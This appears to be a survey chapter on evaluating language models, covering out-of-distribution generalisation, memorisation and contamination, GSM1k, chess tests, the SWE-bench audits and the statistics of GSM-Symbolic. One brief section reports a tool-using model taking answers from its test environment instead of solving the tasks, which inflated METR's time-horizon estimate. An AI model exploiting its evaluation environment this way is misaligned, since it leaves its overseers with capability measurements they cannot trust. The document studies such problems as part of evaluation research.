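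Researchers can also give up realism and train a model on data they know completely. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a small language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain practically no typing errors, so a misspelt word is new to the model. The experimenters control the size of the shift by choosing what percentage of words to alter, with one error in each.

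### Removing one style from a web corpus

The most informative large-scale experiment of this kind concerns images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned pictures on the web, where sketches and paintings are common. It recognised objects in sketches and paintings far better than older models trained mostly on photographs, and many researchers took this as a sign of OOD generalisation. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the sketches and paintings from the training data and tested again.

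They started from about 200 million captioned web images and labelled 19,000 of them by hand as natural images (mostly photographs), renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest, and kept only images classified with high confidence, at a threshold where 98% of the choices were correct. This left 57 million natural images, which they named LAION-Natural. They removed misplaced images from the test sets in the same way, then trained CLIP from scratch on different collections of equal size.

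| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, such as collages, but their absence doesn't explain the drop, because putting renditions back was enough to restore the score (last row). The model trained only on natural images had about 0.4 times the accuracy of its counterpart on most rendition tests, and this ratio stayed much the same from 4 million to 57 million training images.

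An earlier study by some of the same researchers deleted only the training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 11 million renditions remained in the training data after that deletion. They therefore distinguish *sample contamination*, where the training data contain copies of test items, from *domain contamination*, where the training data contain other items of the same kind.

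The language model Olmo 3 may have kept its GSM8K score when trained without the leaked questions because it has a general skill in arithmetic, or because the remaining data contain so many similar problems that the leaked ones made no difference. Only removing all problems of that kind from the training data could distinguish these explanations, but kinds of text problem are rarely as easy to separate as photographs and drawings.

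### Prompts that training could never contain

In formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, a tester can prove that a prompt is OOD. Consider the language $a^n b^n$, whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Two rules define it:

- **R1:** there are as many a's as b's.
- **R2:** all the a's come before all the b's.

Suppose a model trained on such strings has to continue the prompt *bbaab*. The prompt already breaks R2, and no continuation can repair that, but the model can still satisfy R1. The prompt has three b's and two a's, so adding one a gives *bbaaba*, with three of each. If the model adds only a b, or stops at once, it breaks R1 as well. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use the term *rule extrapolation* for cases where a model continues to follow one rule although the prompt has broken another.

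No string in the language begins with *bbaab*, so the prompt has a probability of exactly zero in training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out what this means for the test loss. For a true distribution $p$ and a model $q$, the expected loss is

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log q(x)$$

Every string that starts with *bbaab* has $p(x) = 0$ and drops out of the sum, so two models can have the same perfect loss and still continue the prompt completely differently. This is a pure case of underspecification, because even unlimited data from the same source would give no reason to prefer one model over the other.

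Reizinger and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. A model with ordinary training followed R1 on 43.7% of OOD prompts, averaged over 20 runs. They trained two more models, one with an added signal that encouraged R1 and one with a signal that discouraged it. All three reached the same test loss but differed widely in how often they followed R1. They also prove that a model can match its training distribution almost perfectly and still be unable to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This related result covers prompts that are merely very rare, which is closer to the situation of a web-trained model.

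Mészáros and colleagues extended the experiment to six languages and several architectures. The table shows how often three of the architectures followed R1 on OOD prompts. The *Transformer* is the design behind most current language models, the LSTM is an older network that reads one token at a time, and Mamba is a recent alternative to the Transformer. The first column of figures is for a model that picks every token at random.

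| Language | R1 | Random | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any mix of a's and b's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 86.2% | 59.1% | 44.5% |
| b's, then a's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| $a^n b^n$ | As many a's as b's | 15.4% | 37.6% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | Equal numbers of all three | 0.3% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Two kinds of bracket, correctly nested | Square brackets pair up and nest | 12.7% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
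| Two kinds of bracket, nesting optional | Square brackets pair up | 12.7% | 100% | 68.4% | 98.0% |

The Transformer did well on the last four languages and badly on the first two, which require it to track whether a number is even or odd. Its 6.7% is not really a failure to extrapolate, because it followed the even-number rule on only 15.8% of ordinary prompts. Its test loss on that language was 0.039, compared with 0.037 for the LSTM, which followed the rule every time, so the failure was barely visible in the loss even within the training distribution. The accuracies also somewhat overstate typical performance, because Mészáros and colleagues report the largest values they measured and results varied a lot between the five runs.

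The training data do not determine how to continue *bbaab*, so counting R1 as the correct rule to follow needs a justification. Mészáros and colleagues base theirs on a preference for simplicity. An ideal learner would give each program that explains the training data a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest version of the program, and then continue the prompt as the heavily weighted programs do. Nobody can compute this ideal, but the Transformer's training looked roughly compatible with it. On $a^n b^n$, the Transformer first learned the easier rule of putting a's before b's, and only later learned to match their numbers. The argument is informal, and someone with a different notion of simplicity could defend a different continuation.

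### The dispute over coverage

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of OOD generalisation. One can reply that CLIP does recognise sketches, however it learned to. A user with a sketch does not benefit from knowing that the model would have failed if its developers had withheld sketches from the training data. If a corpus covers practically everything people ask about, a model's success should still count even when it comes from that coverage.

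A better argument for this side is that wide coverage can produce a general procedure. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained small Transformers on tasks that each correspond to a direction in space. Training covered all directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, so 180° would include every possible task. When the angle was below about 120°, the models handled new tasks inside the covered region but failed outside it. Above that, they succeeded in every direction, including those left out of training. On this evidence, coverage and generalisation are not rival explanations, because wide enough coverage led to generalisation.

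*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives developers another reason to care about coverage, though it defines the word differently, as the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers. It shows that coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for later training, or for picking the best of many attempts, to succeed.

People use test scores to predict how a model will handle new questions, but a score that depends on the training data covering the test questions is no guide to questions the data doesn't cover. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studies this problem in small artificial tasks. It defines pattern matching as replacing one fragment of an input with another that has played the same role in training, and computes from the training data alone which inputs this method can handle. Models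 did not reliably succeed on other inputs, even when those inputs were in-distribution by the usual definition. Working out which inputs the training examples support may therefore be more informative than labelling a test in-distribution or OOD.

More coverage can also make generalisation worse. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models given all of their earlier working with models given only the subproblem at hand. The extra context can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the right one, and the model may then learn the wrong rule.

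The two positions conflict less than they seem to, and a follow-up to the LAION-Natural study suggests how much each explains. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on data sets of similar size with different mixtures of styles. A model that had seen almost only photographs recognised 19.5% of the objects in a set of sketches. With paintings, clip art and other styles in the training data, but no sketches, the figure rose to 30.1%. It reached 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of the objects in the test. Other styles therefore accounted for about 11 points of the 25-point gain, and sketches for about 14.

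That division does not hold for very rough line drawings from the game Quick, Draw!, where variety in the other styles did not help. Accuracy on the test sketches was 30.1% without any sketches in training. It fell to 28.1% when Kempf and colleagues added sketches of other objects that were also possible answers in the test, but rose to 36.9% when the added sketches showed objects that were not possible answers. They suggest that where accuracy fell, the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data.

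If users know what a model will have to do and that its training covered it, the source of its success makes little practical difference to them. But a claim that the model can handle new kinds of problem needs evidence from problems its training didn't cover. For sketches, the relevant figure for that claim is 30.1%, even though the model that people would actually use scores 44.3%.

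## Memorised answers and the test sets built to exclude them

When training data contain the answers to test questions, a model can score well by *memorisation*, which means answering from stored training examples rather than by a procedure that would also work on new examples. Researchers use the term for at least four different things, and a method that detects one can miss the others.

### Four kinds of memorisation

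*Verbatim recall* is when a model reproduces text from its training data. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects, each with an identifier, a description of a fault and a human-written reference fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only one task's identifier, wrote out details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

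Completing a question from its identifier alone is convincing evidence that a model has memorised it, since nobody can deduce a fix from a label. Failure is much weaker evidence against memorisation, because the model may have learned from the text without being able to recite it, or may need a different prompt. OpenAI had GPT-5 try different prompts on the tested model over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the reference fix, so a third model had to check that it had not given the answer away. Even a successful completion does not prove that the model relies on the memorised text when it solves the task normally.

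*Recall of near-copies* means that the training data contain the question reworded or slightly changed. The usual way to find copies is *n-gram overlap*, where an n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often delete training documents that share too many n-grams with a benchmark. It quotes a GSM8K problem that begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week" and asks how many pages he writes in a year. That sentence contains five runs of eight words. None of them appears in the rewording "Twice a week, James posts a letter of three pages to each of two friends", so a filter looking for eight-word runs would let it through. A filter looking for three-word runs would catch it, but would also delete every page that contains "twice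 a week".

Developers can instead compare numerical representations of meaning (*embeddings*), which is better at detecting reworded text. They still have to choose a cutoff for similarity, and two problems about letters may have similar embeddings but require quite different calculations. Both methods also need the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

A *likelihood-based membership test* needs only the model's probabilities. Models tend to give higher probability to text they have trained on, so a tester can compute the average log-probability of a question per character:

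$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. Dividing by $c$ makes the result comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. An unusually high value suggests that the model was trained on the question or something close to it. But predictable text gets a high value even if it is new, and the probabilities needed for the test are unavailable for many commercial models.

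*Recall of a solution template* means that the model has stored a sequence of steps and fits new numbers into it. The answer to the letter problem is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Zhang and colleagues later had people write another problem, in which a guitarist breaks three strings a week at $3 each, so his yearly cost is 3 × 3 × 52 = 468. The rule "multiply everything and then multiply by 52" solves both problems, but they share hardly any words, so neither n-gram overlap nor a likelihood test would connect them.

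Schools teach such templates deliberately, and knowing them is part of being good at arithmetic. It becomes a weakness if the model applies a template where it does not fit, for example if the guitarist takes four weeks off. Testers look for this weakness by changing a question so that the usual steps give a wrong answer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test on English sentences that share a grammatical form but differ in meaning. Performance fell by over 40%, even for o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

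The fourth kind is *dependence on frequency*. A model may carry out a real procedure but do it more reliably when the task or the answer is common in its training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains such effects as a result of training language models to predict the next word in a particular body of text. One of its examples is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places after it in the alphabet. The paper also argues that it is remarkable that a next-word predictor can handle rot-13 at all.

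A tester can detect this dependence by correlating accuracy with how often each item appears in a large collection of text. But common items are often easier for other reasons, as when everyday sums have smaller numbers. A better design compares equally difficult tasks that differ in frequency. Shifting letters by 12 places takes the same steps as shifting them by 13, but a shift of 12 rarely appears on web pages. The tester also has to assume that the collection resembles the model's training data.

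### GSM1k: writing the same test again

If memorised questions inflate a score, the score should drop on new questions that are otherwise the same. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, applied this idea to GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. They had people write a second test, GSM1k, without help from any language model. According to Scale AI, the team included school mathematics teachers and worked for three weeks.

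Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new problem with the same number. Reviewers checked it, and then other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. If their answer differed from the intended one, the problem was discarded. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final audit. Zhang and colleagues then cut the set to 1,205 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models have more trouble with large numbers.

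They checked the match in three ways:

- People saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K appeared, did about equally well on both tests. This check is weak for one of them, GPT-2, since it solves less than 1% of either.

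Zhang and colleagues then ran the models on both tests with the same prompt, which contained five solved GSM8K problems. They repeated the comparison with a prompt whose examples were not taken from GSM8K. The table gives the results for eight of the more than 60 models, with the change from GSM8K to GSM1k in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change | Change with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
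| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 | −5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 | +0.6 |

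Yi-6B-Chat has the largest loss, at 8 points. Summaries of GSM1k often give the largest loss as 13 points, a figure from the first version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, from May 2024. The revised version uses 1,205 problems instead of 1,250. It also raises the limit on models' answers from 256 tokens to 1,000, because the old limit had cut some of them off mid-solution. Microsoft's Phi-3 lost almost 10 points in the first version, but no Phi-3 model loses more than 4.4 in the revised one.

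The last column shows that single rows are unreliable. The standard error of a difference is between one and two points, and the difference also depends on the prompt. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, and its GSM1k score went from 3 points above its GSM8K score to 6 points below. The scoring software counts an answer in an unexpected format as wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns across a developer's models. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, whatever their size, while the leading models of 2024 lost little or nothing with the standard prompt.

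Even the models whose scores dropped most could solve new problems. Phi-2's score dropped 6 points, but it still answered half of GSM1k correctly, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### Why contamination is not the whole cause

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether the models that lost the most accuracy had seen GSM8K in training. They compared each model's loss of accuracy with the average log-probability per character it gave to the GSM8K test set. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.03). They call this figure $r^2$ in the abstract but report it as the correlation in the analysis. Each extra percentage point of lost accuracy was associated with a rise of 0.012 in log-probability per character, which makes a 200-character question about 11 times as probable.

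Models that give the test set a higher probability tend to lose more accuracy, as expected if some had partly memorised it. But the correlation is modest, and the exceptions suggest other causes. Mixtral-8x22B gave the test set the lowest probability of all the models and its fine-tuned version gave it the highest, yet they lost similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. Llemma, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, gave the test set a high probability but lost hardly any accuracy.

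Math-Shepherd is the opposite exception. Its accuracy drops sharply, but it assigns a fairly low probability to the GSM8K questions. Its developers trained it with a second model that marked each step of its solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this marking may have taught it the right chains of reasoning for GSM8K even if the questions never appeared in the training data. It would then be recalling templates, which a likelihood test on the questions cannot detect. Zhang and colleagues add that scores can also be inflated without a leak, if developers collect training data that resemble a benchmark or use benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

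The leading models may have lost little accuracy because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models had learned enough arithmetic that having seen GSM8K made no difference. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that lost no accuracy, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models. Their argument is reasonable, though it relies on one family of models.

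A model that does equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k does not depend on having seen the particular questions. It may still depend on having seen questions of the same type, because GSM1k matches GSM8K's style, length and range of answers as closely as its writers could manage. For example, the guitar problem, which comes from GSM1k, can be solved with the template for the letter problem.

### Chess positions from familiar to unfamiliar

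GSM1k compares questions that a model may have seen with questions it cannot have seen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, instead graded questions by how much related material probably exists. They could do this without the models' training data because records of chess games show which positions are common. They built three groups of 500 positions:

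- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Near positions come from ten random legal moves by each side. They are not in the database but still look like the early part of a game.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

Each model received a position in standard text notation and had to name the best move. The table shows how often the move broke the rules. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

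| Model | Familiar | Near | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows use one of the two move notations that the models had to supply and the last two rows use the other, so small differences between companies mean nothing. (In the second notation, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning broke the rules in at least 70% of the unfamiliar positions.)

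Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence. An unfamiliar position may well be harder to play, but the rules are the same, so someone who knows them should slow down rather than start breaking them.

They also measured how much worse each move was than the best one according to a chess engine, in hundredths of a pawn. Among its legal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 26 in familiar positions, 292 in near ones and 537 in unfamiliar ones. This is weaker evidence, as Pleiss and colleagues accept, because the positions also differ in difficulty for a player with no human games to remember. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned only by playing itself, varied between 4 and 54 across the three groups.

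Check also confounds the comparison of illegal moves. The side to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with it, which rules out most moves. Positions with check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar group, depending on the model. Among positions without check, every model still made illegal moves more often in unfamiliar positions than in near ones, though by a smaller margin. GPT-4o's rate, for example, was 32.7% in near positions and 51.7% in unfamiliar ones.

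Claude's 72% is also partly due to a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which 40% of its answers on unfamiliar positions reached. Excluding the answers that were cut off lowers the figure to 54.3%.

Moderate reasoning effort reduced GPT-5's average loss, with illegal moves counted as the maximum loss, by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in near ones and 65% in unfamiliar ones, using about 3,400, 11,800 and 17,000 tokens per position respectively. The largest gain was in the near positions, which are absent from the database, and illegal moves disappeared there entirely. In unfamiliar positions, GPT-5 made illegal moves 0.9% of the time without check and 21.9% of the time when it had to deal with check. These results fit poorly with the suggestion by Pleiss and colleagues that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, which they base on the smaller gain per token in unfamiliar positions. The newest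 model in the study dates from February 2026 and ran without extended reasoning.

### Newer, hidden and freshly generated questions

Testers have three main ways to make questions that a model cannot have seen. One is to use questions written after the model's training data end. These questions don't need to be kept secret, but the training data can have several end dates, because midtraining and fine-tuning often add later material. A new question can also be a near-copy of an old one. The questions are no longer protected once developers train the next model. If scores fall on newer questions, those questions may also be harder.

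Another way is to keep the questions hidden, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k and as the ARC puzzle benchmarks do with some of their sets. Testing a commercial model still means sending it the questions. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies do not usually train on questions sent this way, but they held back a few problems in case one did. Hidden questions can also resemble public ones, and a developer who sees only the scores can still tune a model towards the test. Outsiders also cannot check hidden questions for mistakes.

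The remaining way to exclude memorised answers is to have a program generate new questions for every test, so that no exact question need appear twice. Zhang and colleagues describe benchmarks that store each problem as a function and draw new numbers each time, and GSM-Symbolic does this for GSM8K. But such a program covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, and every version of a problem has the same solution template. Generators can also introduce unintended differences, as happened with check in the random chess positions.

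Hiding the questions does not seem to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and called one *saturated* when its best models had become statistically indistinguishable near the highest score reached. Their index compares the scores of the best and fifth-best model, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the standard error of the difference:

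$$S = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^{2}\right)$$

An index near 1 means that the test no longer separates the models. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Public and private benchmarks did not differ noticeably in saturation, but expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

Neither finding is firm, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks are private, and the benchmarks made by experts, crowd workers and machines differ in age, which is associated with saturation. The count of 29 also depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only $\sqrt{n}$ questions, so that very large tests do not dominate. For a test with 500 questions and scores of 80% and 74%, this gives an index of 0.80, but counting all 500 questions gives 0.006. The ranking of the benchmarks changes little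 between the two versions, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation bands. Larger tests also score as less saturated partly because the formula includes test size.

Saturation does not measure memorisation. A hidden test can exclude memorised answers and still saturate quickly, because the models may all have mastered the skill it tests.

### The SWE-bench audits

Errors in a test can make memorisation more useful. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a program's code and a description of a fault, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct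 solution need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without prior knowledge of the tests, the highest score possible without such knowledge would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so further gains may come from knowing what the tests check for. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a specific parameter name that the description did not give, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the name from the software's later history.

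OpenAI questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce fixes or exact details for some tasks. OpenAI does not say how many tasks, so the audit shows that the models had seen part of the benchmark but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its method had found fewer and milder leaks.

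OpenAI later withdrew this recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

By either count, fewer than 73% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, and the score cannot be used to tell which. A benchmark needs correct questions as well as few leaks, and SWE-bench Pro had looked like the better test because it had fewer leaks.

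### Answers found in the test environment

A model that uses tools may also find an answer in the test environment instead of working it out, even if the question is new. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 while estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. R&D World reported that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

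## Controlled changes to a question

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a question can edit the question instead of replacing it. This produces a *variant*, a question made from an existing one by a controlled change with a known effect on the answer. Because GSM1k's problems are all new, testers can only compare two overall scores. Variants also let them compare results question by question, and help them identify which kind of change causes mistakes.

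### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

In one GSM8K problem, a woman gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62. The model has to work out how many balls came in the tube, which is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. A tester could change this problem in at least four ways.

| Change | Example | Correct answer | Error that a failure suggests |
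|---|---|---|---|
| Name or wording | The woman gets another name | 14 | The model relies on details that don't matter |
| Numbers | 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings, 238 in total | 90, by the same steps | The model recalls a stored answer, or makes an arithmetic slip |
| Irrelevant clause | "Five of the blocks are red" | 14 | The model uses every number it finds |
| Small change of meaning | "up to 62" becomes "up by 62" | 62 | The model applies a familiar method where it doesn't fit |

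An *invariance test* changes a question in a way that should not affect the answer, such as using a new name or adding an irrelevant clause. A model that fails is sensitive to something it should ignore. A *contrast set* puts a question next to minimally different versions that have different answers, so failure shows that the model missed a detail that matters. Changing the numbers in a question falls between the two, because the answer changes but the method stays the same.

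Both ideas became popular in language research in 2020. Ribeiro and colleagues included invariance tests in CheckList, a method they adapted from software engineering for testing one behaviour at a time. Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which people who know a dataset well edit its test questions by hand.

Neither kind of test is enough on its own. A program that prints 14 whatever the input would pass every invariance test on the toy problem. A program that always subtracts the blocks, animals and rings from the number after the word "up" would also give correct answers when the numbers change. Of the four changes in the table, only the one from "up to" to "up by" would expose the error. BERT's word-overlap rule also passes many invariance tests. For example, replacing "judge" with "doctor" in both sentences leaves the overlap intact, so the rule gives the same label.

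### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), changes names and numbers. The researchers picked 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template. They marked the names and numbers as variables, gave each variable a range, and added conditions such as divisibility so that the answer would be a whole number. A program filled in each template 50 times. The researchers read ten samples from every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

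This produced 5,000 questions in 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every template in each set. The team ran 25 models on them with eight solved examples in the prompt, and took the most probable token at every step where the model allowed it. They also wrote versions, called GSM-NoOp, with an added clause that sounds relevant but isn't. The table gives some of their results. The last two models are early reasoning models from OpenAI.

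| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

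Most models did somewhat worse on the variants. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores stayed close to the originals. Most of the drop came from changing the numbers. Scores also varied across the 50 sets, even though every set needs the same reasoning steps. Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

The added clause lowered scores far more. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. When the prompt included eight solved variants of the same question, all without the extra clause, Llama 3 8B's score did not recover, though some weaker models improved considerably.

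Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis that language models in general can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They also mention contamination as a possible cause of the lower scores on the variants.

In the published results, five base models have exactly the same mean and standard deviation on the variants as their fine-tuned versions, which suggests a copying error. The largest loss (24 points, for Gemma 7B) and the largest gain (14 points, for Llama 3 8B) both occur in these pairs.

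### The sampling error of a hundred questions

Phi-3-mini got 85 of the 100 original questions right. The standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036$$

or about 3.6 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 78% to 92%. Its drop of 4.3 points on the variants is only 1.2 times this standard error.

Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless found most of the drops statistically significant, because they used a one-sample t-test, which compares the 50 variant scores with the original score as if the original were exact. Phi-3-mini's variant scores have a standard deviation of 2.94, so the standard error of their mean is 2.94/√50, or about 0.4 points, and a drop of 4.3 points is about ten standard errors. The finding of significance depends almost entirely on ignoring the uncertainty in the original 85%.

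Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. For each of the 25 models, they tested whether the two scores differed, treating both as uncertain. Three models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results are the suspect rows for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of a real drop. On seven models from different families, the p-value was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest.

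They also found that the differences between the 50 sets were consistent with chance. Even if a model has the same probability of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 will vary. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores differed by about 15 points, which is the gap to expect across 50 sets with its standard deviation of 3.4 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that this misses the point. They argue that whether someone solves a problem should depend on whether they understand it, not on the names in it, so an ideal reasoner's score would hardly vary. They accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

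The spread between sets is no larger than chance predicts for a model that sometimes fails on a problem it can solve. This doesn't settle whether the model understands the problem, which is better examined by looking at each template separately than by the total score on a set. In a later re-run of GSM-Symbolic, Gemma 2 27B averaged 88% but was right every time or wrong every time on only 56% of the templates. However, one mistake in 51 questions is enough to break a perfect record on a template, and that mistake may be in the arithmetic.

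### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent questions

The 50 variants of one template need the same steps, so a model that solves one of them will probably solve the others. Each further variant therefore adds less information than a new question would. Let $T$ be the number of templates and $m$ the number of variants of each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of a model's accuracy between templates, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance of its results within a template. The standard error of its score on the variants is then

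$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)}$$

Adding variants shrinks only the last term. Suppose a model always solves 70 of the 100 templates and solves the other 30 half of the time, for an accuracy of 85%. Then $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.0525 and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.075, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Treating the 5,000 questions as independent would give 0.5 points. With a million variants per template, the standard error would still be 2.3 points, because the test has only 100 templates.

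Comparing each original question with its own variants removes part of this uncertainty. A hard template tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels in the difference. For the imaginary model, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points if the tester treats the two tests as separate samples of templates, and 2.8 points if the tester pairs them. A six-point drop would be 1.4 standard errors without pairing and 2.2 with it, which is enough to pass the usual significance threshold. Nearly all of the remaining 2.8 points comes from the original questions, since each template has only one.

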